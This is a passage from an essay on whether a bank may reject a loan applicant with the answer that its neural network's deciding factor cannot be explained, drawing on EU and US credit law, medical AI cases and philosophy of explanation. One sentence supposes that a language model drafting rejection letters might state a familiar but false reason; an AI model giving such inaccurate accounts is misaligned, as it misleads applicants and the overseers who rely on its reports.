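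Researchers would also have to make sure they were teaching the right cue. If the men in a collection were older than the women, a network could use signs of age to tell them apart. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how a diabetic eye disease appears in men and women. To address this problem, they selected 2,967 photographs so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and other factors.

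### What unexplained cases can't settle

These cases are all well known because they are striking. When a network turns out to rely on something obvious, such as a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, researchers may fix the network without publishing the finding. Machine results therefore probably resist explanation less often than the famous cases suggest. On the other hand, networks may also rely on strange distinctions that go unreported because nobody has noticed them. So a collection of cases can't show how common conceptual gaps are.

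As with AlphaGo's move 37, how long a result has gone unexplained is also poor evidence that people lack the concepts to understand it. People have been looking for the retinal cues since 2018, and they found several within a few years.

### Checking an answer without an explanation

If every step of a mathematical proof is valid and the statement it proves is the intended one, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof or how often the author has been wrong before. This is why mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day without trusting Claude or understanding the argument.

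Unlike a mathematical theorem, a network's prediction of a patient's sex from a retinal photograph comes without a proof, so the only way to check the network is to compare its answers with what is known about the patients. A medical record can confirm a patient's sex immediately, but doctors may have to wait years to learn whether a prediction of disease was right. The comparison also shows only how often the network is right about patients like those already tested. A valid proof holds wherever it is used, but the accuracy of the network that Korot and colleagues trained fell by about eight percentage points at another hospital.

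An explanation doesn't remove the need for this record. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, collects examples of medical reasoning that was convincing but wrong. Doctors gave some patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the disease less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. A medical explanation is a claim that somebody still has to test, whereas a correct explanation of why a theorem holds is itself a proof.

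The bank's decision is like the medical cases, since no proof could show that the applicant would have failed to repay. A doctor can follow patients regardless of what the network predicted, but the bank learns who defaults only among the people it lends to. Because it rejected this applicant, it will never find out whether the network was right about her. It could estimate how often the network is wrong about people like her by lending to a small random sample of those it would otherwise reject and recording how many repay.

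## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

The bank may owe the applicant an explanation even if it can show that its network predicts defaults well. Premise 5 of the bank's argument is that nobody owes an explanation that nobody can give. For credit decisions, legislators in the European Union and the United States have set out what a rejected applicant is owed, and they put the duty on the organisation that uses the system. A network can't pay a fine or appear in court, so the bank has to answer for a message saying that no explanation is possible, whether the network or a member of staff wrote it.

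Laws and judgments are good evidence of what institutions demand, but they don't show that anyone can meet the demand truthfully. A parliament could require lenders to explain every loan rejection completely in one sentence, even though some rejections might be impossible to explain that way.

### The European right to an explanation

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply to the bank. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The bank may make such a decision if it needs to for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents, but it must let her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

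Lawyers disagreed for years about what that phrase requires. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Under their reading, a bank could give every applicant much the same information. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of its introduction.

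Lenders often buy their scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear which company has to explain them. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a score from the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An agency can therefore owe a customer an explanation even if the lender turned the customer down.

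### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled most of the argument over Article 15 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK was refused even though her credit score was good.

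An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the person it assessed meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had at the very least failed to give sufficient reasons why it couldn't provide the information. This finding is a problem for the bank, because its message gives no evidence for its claim that people lack the concept. A court could reject the message for that reason alone, without deciding whether the claim is true.

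CK then had to return to court to get the ruling enforced. CDBF, a centre for banking and financial law in Geneva, reports that the administrative court in Vienna thought she should receive at least the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values assigned to her. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22) that a customer in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can challenge the decision, which a general leaflet wouldn't let her do.

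According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the CJEU also ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Neither would be concise or intelligible. A printout of the network's weights would fail for the same reason.

The CJEU also held that complicated calculations do not release a company from its duty to explain, so the bank could not refuse because of a complexity gap. It would have to find a shorter account that is still true. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell a customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell her, "With two fewer late payments, you would have been accepted."

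The judgment doesn't address factors for which people have no concept. The bank might argue that no intelligible statement of the "principles actually applied" exists in such a case. But the duty exists to let people contest decisions, and the applicant needs to contest hers just as much when people lack a concept for the factor as when the arithmetic is long, so a court would probably reason the same way about both. A court would find it harder to decide whether a statement about late payments is enough on its own, since it describes how the result varies but not the principle behind it.

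### Reasons that a company wants to keep secret

The bank might know the deciding factor but want to protect a commercial method. The CJEU accepts that an explanation can touch on trade secrets or other people's data, but it doesn't let the company decide what to withhold. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the Austrian rule as section 4(6) of the country's data protection act.

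The same procedure would help test a claimed conceptual gap, though the court didn't design it for that. An authority with the model and the files could run tests that an applicant can't. The judgment prompted Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), to write to the trade body for financial service providers about what people can demand to know about credit scoring.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

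The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, Article 86 applies when the organisation using a high-risk AI system, called the deployer, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

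Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that help run critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a loan officer who reads the network's score and then makes his own decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

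Article 86 is unclear about how much explanation it requires. A bank could describe the network's role ("its score decided the matter") and the main elements of the decision ("your debts and repayment record") without saying how the network combined them. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the GDPR's definition of the right carries over to the AI Act, which would close this gap. It also wants guidelines to ensure that consumers can act on the explanations.

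Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

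One complication is that the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. She could add that legislators postponed the main rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell her why it turned her down.

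The other complication concerns older systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt the bank from Article 86 as long as it made no such changes to its network. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the exemption as applying to the "high-risk obligations", but it is unclear whether these include a customer's right to an explanation. As of the end of November 2026, no court appears to have decided either point, so the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

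### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks scored loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her she can request them. The act covers business credit as well as consumer credit, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, so it applies to a loan for a work van.

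Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons for its decision. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank's message is even less informative than "your score was too low", so it wouldn't meet the requirement either.

An official commentary on Regulation B fills in the details:

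- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- It has to disclose a factor even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. "Length of residence" will do, without adding that the period was too short.
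- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

These rules require less than a full account of what produced the decision. If the network has found a pattern in the timing of payments that no loan officer can describe, the bank could still comply by writing "timing of payments", provided this was a principal reason. The timing is a fact in the applicant's file even if the pattern has no name. American law avoids much of the problem of missing concepts because it requires the bank to name the inputs that mattered, not the distinction the network drew between them. The applicant would learn where to look for a mistake in her file, but might not know what to change.

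This approach works less well when a score depends on hundreds of factors that each have little effect. Four reasons would then explain only a small part of the score, and it isn't clear that any of them would be a "principal" reason.

### The withdrawn circular

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed the bank's excuse in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said lenders must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender couldn't defend itself by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, and it couldn't use an algorithm that prevented it from giving accurate reasons.

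The CFPB's reasoning is almost the reverse of premise 5. The bank reasons that it has no duty to explain because it can't, while the CFPB reasoned that the bank may not use a system it can't explain because it has a duty to explain. On the CFPB's view, it is fair to demand an explanation the lender can't give, because the lender created the problem by choosing that model and can choose a different one.

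A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to pick reasons from the sample form in Regulation B unless they were the real ones. For example, a lender that rejected someone because of her profession couldn't tick "insufficient income". The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal didn't change the act or Regulation B, because the circulars had only set out how the CFPB read them. Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons, and neither the act nor the regulation makes an exception for complex models. An applicant could still make the 2022 circular's argument in court under the same provisions, but she couldn't cite the circular as the agency's current position. Lenders also have less reason to expect the CFPB to bring a case.

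Regulation B changed in 2026, but apparently not in its requirements for notices of reasons. According to the official summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July amends only the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* describes a second rule, which covers the data that lenders collect and report on small-business lending.

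The July rule may still affect what an applicant can do with a reason she is given. NCLC reports that the CFPB now asserts that the act doesn't cover disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. Suppose the bank admits that it rejected her because of her postcode, and postcodes in her city closely follow ethnicity. On the CFPB's reading, the effect on her ethnic group alone would no longer make the rejection unlawful under the act. She would have to show that the bank treated her differently because of her ethnicity, which is much harder to prove from a letter.

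### Explanations between opponents

All these rules assume that the company will choose the reasons honestly. In 2022 the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues challenged that assumption in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They criticized software that produces reasons for a finished model's decisions after the fact. Such software can help an engineer fix her own model, since she has no motive to mislead herself. But a rejected applicant wants a reason she can challenge, and the bank would rather give her one she'll accept.

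This conflict matters more if a decision has several correct explanations, and Bordt and his colleagues argue that a complex model's decisions generally have many. Different explanation programs can identify different facts as decisive, and so can the same program with different settings. The company chooses both, so it can choose the explanation that suits it without writing anything plainly false.

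The problem also arises outside neural networks. The commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way to select principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here is an invented case in which the pass mark is 70 and the applicant has 42 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
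|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Time at address | 12 | 26 | 20 |
| Debts | 20 | 30 | 32 |

She lost the most points on time at her address (14) when compared with people who just passed, but on savings (20) when compared with all applicants. Both methods are lawful, and neither answer is false. With three factors the bank could list them all, but with forty factors and room for four reasons, the two methods might produce quite different letters. So even a model simple enough to write on a card doesn't always have a single "principal reason" for a decision.

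The CJEU's suggestion of stating what would have changed the result leaves a similar choice. Suppose the network rejects people from certain postcodes unless they have savings. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that savings would have got her the loan, and never mention her postcode. The requirement to describe the procedure *actually applied* ought to prevent this, since her postcode was among the data used, but she would have to suspect the omission before she could complain about it.

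Bordt and his colleagues conclude that explanations produced after a decision can't serve their legal purpose when the parties' interests conflict. They also point out that an outside examiner without access to the model has no good way to tell whether an explanation is right, and that an examiner with access may learn more by testing the model directly than by reading the explanation.

I think this is too strong as a verdict on every explanation, though it's a powerful objection to trusting the company's choice.

 

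An examiner can run the network again to check whether a statement such as "two fewer late payments would have changed the result" is true. The objection shows that a lender may have chosen a true statement to hide another one. Regulators could limit this by making lenders choose their method before they know whom they will reject, although a lender could still choose the method that makes it look best overall.

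### The bank's letter under these rules

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What the applicant should receive | Would "two fewer late payments would have changed the result" be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, or an agency whose score it draws on strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied, and how they used her data | It would help, but the bank may have to say more about the other data it used |
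| Article 86 of the AI Act | The bank | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not alone, because it doesn't describe the system's role |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The bank | The specific principal reasons | Probably, if late payments were the only principal reason |

The message that people have no concept for the deciding factor would fail under all three rules, because it doesn't identify any of the applicant's data, describe any part of the procedure or give a specific reason. This is so even if the message is true, because none of the rules makes an exception for factors that people can't understand.

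The bank could comply with much less than a full account of its network. None of these rules require Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy. The CJEU rejected the complete formula as an explanation because a customer couldn't use it, and American lenders don't have to say how a factor worked. Both legal systems therefore treat partial accounts as useful, which counts against premise 4, at least when someone wants to contest a decision or correct a file.

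But the partial account still has to be true. The duty to explain can encourage false explanations, because a regulator can easily spot a refusal to explain, while a letter that blames the applicant's debts looks like compliance even if her debts had little to do with the rejection. If the bank lets a language model write the letter, the model might give a familiar but false reason without anyone at the bank intending it. A lender that fears being penalized for giving no explanation has a motive not to check the model's letters closely.

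If the bank's engineers can't establish which facts mattered, the bank can't send a lawful letter. It can't use complexity as an excuse in the EU, and in the United States it would have to persuade a judge to recognize an exception that isn't in the regulation. It can, however, switch to a scoring method whose reasons its staff can identify.

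## When "it cannot be explained" is a legitimate answer

The law specifies what the bank's letter must contain, but laws can require too much or too little. Suppose the bank is honest and its best analysts really can't describe the deciding factor. Whether it wrongs the applicant by rejecting her without an explanation is a moral question, and the answer depends on the last two premises of the bank's argument. Premise 4 is that an account that omits the factor can't be both true and useful, and premise 5 is that nobody owes an explanation that nobody can give.

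Premise 5 does not excuse a bank that made an explanation impossible by choosing an opaque network. A dealer who sells the same van to two customers can't deliver it to both, but he still wrongs the one who goes without, because he could have refused the second sale. Premise 5 is more plausible when the operator had no acceptable alternative, or when the people affected can get what they need without an explanation.

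### What people need explanations for

The applicant may want to contest the decision, correct a mistake, plan her next application or hold somebody responsible. A researcher may want to learn why people default. An account that leaves out the unnamed factor serves some of these purposes much better than others.

If the bank says that two fewer late payments would have got her the loan, the applicant can contest the decision by arguing that those payments weren't late. But she can't argue that the factor is an unfair reason to refuse anyone, because she doesn't know what it is. If it correlates closely with ethnicity, she would be unable to raise her best objection.

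She can correct mistakes in her file without knowing the factor, as long as she can see the data the bank used. Mistakes in the network are harder to find, and even a full explanation of one case may not expose them. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a lending example from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. An applicant who is told he was rejected for having too little collateral can't tell whether that was the real reason or whether the lender disliked his skin colour. Someone who examines many of the lender's decisions can detect the bias.

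The statement about late payments helps her plan, but it may not stay true. It describes her file on one day, with everything else unchanged. By the time her record improves, her balances will have changed, and perhaps the network too, and nobody can say whether the unnamed factor will still count against her. The bank could solve this for her by promising to honour the statement for a year, but people who haven't applied yet still wouldn't know what rule they will face.

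To hold someone responsible, she needs to know who chose the network, how they tested it and what they knew about its mistakes, none of which requires a description of the factor. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work. But legal responsibility remains partly unresolved when a diagnosis made with AI contributes to a patient's harm, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a medical review.

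Such an account is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know why people default, or what AlphaGo recognised in move 37, because it omits exactly that. So premise 4 is largely true for research and for challenges to the fairness of the factor itself, but false for most of what the applicant needs.

### Results in place of reasons

Medicine provides a well-known argument for doing without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the example of paracetamol, which scientists still don't fully understand. They argue that people trust such drugs because of the trials and institutions behind them. The failed heart drugs showed that a convincing explanation can't replace good trial results.

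Some critics call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because a hospital that chooses a less accurate program so that doctors can follow its reasoning will miss diseases that a better program would have caught. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference, partly because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. An accurate program doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. Suppose one program detects 95 of 100 tumours but doctors act on only 80% of its warnings, while a more interpretable one detects 90 and doctors act on 95%. Doctors would treat 76 tumours with the first program and about 86 with the second.

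Those figures are invented, and the real effect could be positive or negative. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more optimistic claim that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm that stays the same can also go out of date. In their example, a program learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. After the factory closes, the program still treats doubtful scans from that area as serious, and surgeons remove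 tumours that would never have caused harm. These mistakes are hard to notice because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks like one whom surgery cured. The bank's mistaken rejections are just as hard to notice.

A track record also supports only the kind of decision that somebody has tested. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true only because hospitals sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, so a doctor who sent them home based on the prediction would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of rules they could read. Hospitals should test a program on the exact decision it is meant to inform, as a defender of black boxes can argue, but somebody has to suspect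 a problem before designing the right test, and readable rules can raise that suspicion.

### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma give the argument from results a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone can trust her memory of breakfast without knowing how memory works. Durán and Formanek had already applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). In medicine, the idea is that a doctor may believe a reliable program's diagnosis even if nobody can follow the program's reasoning.

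This may seem to be just what the bank needs. But reliability in this theory means more than a high score on a test. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the evidence for it into three types:

1. Technical performance, such as accuracy, low error rates and good results on unfamiliar data.
2. Links to established science, including experts' knowledge of the subject.
3. Scrutiny by other people, through debate, testing and replication.

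His example of a system with only the first type is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had presumably found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about either.

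The bank's position is similar. It can measure how accurately its network predicts defaults, but if nobody can describe the deciding factor, nobody can connect it to what economists know about why people fail to repay. This weakens the second type of evidence. Durán doesn't treat any single indicator as decisive, so the bank could still make its case, but it would need much stronger evidence of the other two types.

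Even a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Among doctors who trust the warning, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Likewise, if the bank is right that the applicant is likely to default, it could still offer her a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor.

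Véliz and colleagues add that we can't always separate the prediction from the choice. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and patients can't question assumptions that nobody can see. They also warn that people tend to trust automated advice too much.

Durán and Jongsma object to the common method of explaining a black box by building a simpler model of it, because people then have to trust that the simpler model resembles the original. This is a good reason to check such explanations before accepting them, and an examiner with access to the original network can often do that.

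### Whether people do any better

Another defence of the bank is that people can't reliably explain their decisions either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers had to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't. Norvig likewise says that people decide first and come up with an explanation afterwards, and that this explanation may not be true.

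If so, it could be a double standard to demand more explanation from a network than from a loan officer. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the idea that medical AI must be more transparent than doctors and doubt that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also argue that defenders of such a right treat some automated decisions more strictly than similar matters of policy, without good reason.

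But equal treatment wouldn't help the bank much. If a loan officer told the applicant he had rejected her for a reason beyond human understanding, his manager would not accept that explanation. Even if people partly invent the reasons they give, they commit themselves to claims that others can check. An officer who says her debts are too high has to explain any loan he made to someone with higher debts.

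There are also reasons to hold a network to a higher standard than an officer. The bank can run a network a thousand times on slightly different files, which it can't do with an officer, so it can find out much more easily what would have changed a decision. A network may also decide every application the bank receives, so any bias in it could affect more people than one officer's prejudice would. And if human explanations are as poor as Nisbett and Wilson suggest, perhaps lenders should check their officers' decisions more carefully too.

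### Justified but not explained

Babic and colleagues offer the bank a different defence, that the applicant is asking for the wrong thing. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, a man who fears he has a disease gives blood because the blood service will test it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

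Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision need normative reasons, meaning reasons that justify it. An American appeals court reviewing a trial checks whether the reasons in the judge's written opinion are sound, not whether the judge secretly favoured the police. A patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why the order is fair, given how ill the patients are and how likely each transplant is to succeed. Babic and colleagues apply the same argument to loans, and conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

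This part of their argument is convincing, because an accurate explanation can still describe an outrageous decision. Requiring a justification also restrains the powerful, since they have to make a claim that others can challenge. And it shows some respect for the person who lost out.

The claim that justification can replace explanation is less convincing. The network's record of predicting defaults doesn't show that rejecting *this* applicant was right. An appeals court at least has the trial judge's reasons for the particular case, and Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. So the judge's actual motives do matter when they might have been corrupt, and somebody has to be able to find out what they were.

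Another of their examples supports this. They imagine a transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead to trust, but people could see that this system was unjust only because they understood it. If the deciding factor had been unnamed, an audit of outcomes would have exposed the flaw only if somebody had thought to record what car each patient drove. A justification for the bank's decision therefore has to rule out unacceptable reasons as well as offer good ones.

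### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that operators should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If she is right, the bank's difficulty is usually avoidable, and the bank can't use premise 5 as a defense.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or debts. American courts have used a secret commercial program called COMPAS to predict who will reoffend. Rudin and her co-workers found that a few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as well. In 2018 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a readable model from data on home-equity loans and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

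Readable models are harder to build for photographs and free text. Babic and colleagues support using them for critical decisions where they work, but note that one that matches a complex model can be difficult to find and sometimes may not exist. Durán and Jongsma doubt there would be much point in using AI if readable models were required. That worry is reasonable for a network that analyzes retinal scans, but much weaker for one that analyzes payment records.

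The loan results don't prove that every bank could switch models without losing accuracy. They are several years old, and a lender with richer data might find a larger gap. A loss of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000 applications, some of them rejections of people who would have repaid. The bank can measure its own loss by training both kinds of model on the same files. Until it does, it can't claim that it had no acceptable alternative.

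### A moral right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions, whether a computer or an official makes the decision. One of her examples is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 began using a complex, proprietary model to assess teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and those teachers could find nobody to tell them why.

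Her argument has three steps:

1. People have an important interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to represent their interests to those who decide, adapt their conduct to the rules and get mistakes put right.
2. Opaque institutions threaten this interest, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
3. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a rule that required them.

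*The Right to Explanation* limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. It counts an institution as unavoidable if it distributes goods that people need to have a fair chance. It also says that people have a strong interest in access to credit on fair terms when they need private property to carry out their plans. A woman who needs a van to earn her living would be an example.

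The right mostly covers rules and general patterns of cause and effect, which independent experts would help people understand, so it doesn't require a description of every calculation in the network. But if the bank's rule depends on a factor nobody can describe, the bank can't fully state the rule, and the applicant can't adjust her behavior to it. Vredenburgh's argument would then count against using the network at all, unless the alternatives had intolerable drawbacks.

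Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people generally have a right to an explanation. They argue that, depending on what it means, such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get people what they need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

Nobody can tell how rare these mistakes are by counting complaints, because people don't complain about mistakes they can't detect. An outside examiner could estimate how many there are by investigating a random sample of rejections. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, the bank still owes the applicant the better protection they have in mind, such as an effective audit.

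### An excuse that anyone could use

Even if the bank's answer is sometimes true, accepting it would encourage lenders to give it when it is false. A lender can claim in a moment that people have no concept for the deciding factor, but experts could need months to disprove it. Vredenburgh observes that trade secrecy already hides many algorithms, and that automating decisions such as firing lets managers be less open about their rules.

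Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in every 1,000 rejections really depends on a factor nobody can describe, and 50 depend on something the lender would prefer to hide. If lenders claimed "it cannot be explained" in a fifth of those 50 cases, ten of every eleven such claims would be false, and a regulator who accepted them all would mostly be protecting lenders with something to hide.

The excuse would also discourage honest lenders from learning more. If the bank escaped its duty whenever it didn't understand the factor, its engineers would have a reason not to investigate, and its managers to buy the most opaque model available.

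Banning the answer "it cannot be explained" could encourage lenders to give false reasons instead. A better rule would accept the answer only if the lender let an outside examiner test the claim and paid for the tests. Refusing to explain would then be more expensive than explaining, so lenders would have little to gain by falsely claiming that a decision couldn't be explained.

### The loan and the proof

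The bank's rejection and the machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis both lack an explanation people can follow, but they differ in almost every other important way.

| Question | The rejected loan | The proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a mistake? | Mainly the applicant, who had no say in how the bank decided | Mainly mathematicians who build on the result, and they can choose to wait |
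| Can others check the result? | Not in her case, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay | Yes, anyone can run an independent proof checker |
| Is there an explainable alternative? | Probably, since readable models have done well on similar data | None that anyone has found |
| Has anyone tested the claimed gap? | No | No, and mathematicians have barely begun to study the proof |

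"We can't explain the proof yet" is an acceptable answer if the question is whether the theorem is true, since checkers have confirmed that it is and the theorem gives nobody power over anyone else. It isn't acceptable as a final answer to a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true. "People lack the concepts" wouldn't be acceptable to her either, because nobody has shown that they do.

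The same answer from the bank fails on all four counts. The bank would have a stronger case if the claimed gap had survived an examiner's tests and every readable model had proved much less accurate. It would also need a record of mistakes that covered people it would normally reject. It could then honestly say that it couldn't describe the factor, and using the network might be the least harmful choice, but it would still owe the applicant other things.

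### What should come with a refusal

| What the bank could provide | What it is for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of what would have changed the result | Planning, and disputing facts in the file | It may be true today and false in six months |
| A tested record of the network's mistakes | Finding faults in the network and deciding whether to rely on it | It may be out of date, or leave out people whom the bank rejected |
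| A designation of the factor, given to an examiner | Testing whether the factor stands for something familiar, and research | The applicant can't use it herself |
| A named person who answers for the decision | Holding someone responsible | The person may have no power to change anything |
| An appeal | Contesting the decision | The reviewer may simply defer to the network |

An examiner could use the designation to find the other people the same factor affected and to check whether that factor was only a stand-in for something like postcode.

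The reviewer in an appeal should assess the ordinary facts before seeing the network's score. Otherwise the appeal could become a formality, because people tend to trust automated advice. Babic and colleagues suggest that for decisions of middling importance, people could get a justification on request, as with an appeal. This would spare the bank from writing one for everybody.

A letter from a bank that had done this work might read: "A pattern in your payment dates decided your application. Our analysts can detect it but can't describe it, and an independent examiner has confirmed this. With two fewer late payments, you would have been accepted, and we will honour that for a year. When we lent to a sample of people with the same pattern, three in ten failed to repay. You can ask Ms Okafor, who is responsible for this decision, to review it without the score." This letter doesn't explain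 the decision completely, but the applicant could use it to reapply with fewer late payments, ask for a review, or argue that seven in ten people with the same pattern did repay.

### Rules and research

A transparency rule that requires only "an explanation" lets the operator decide what the explanation is for. Regulators could instead require each item in the table separately, since different people need different items. They could also require lenders to publish how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model. Any approved refusal to explain could expire after a year or two, so that the lender has to keep looking for a description.

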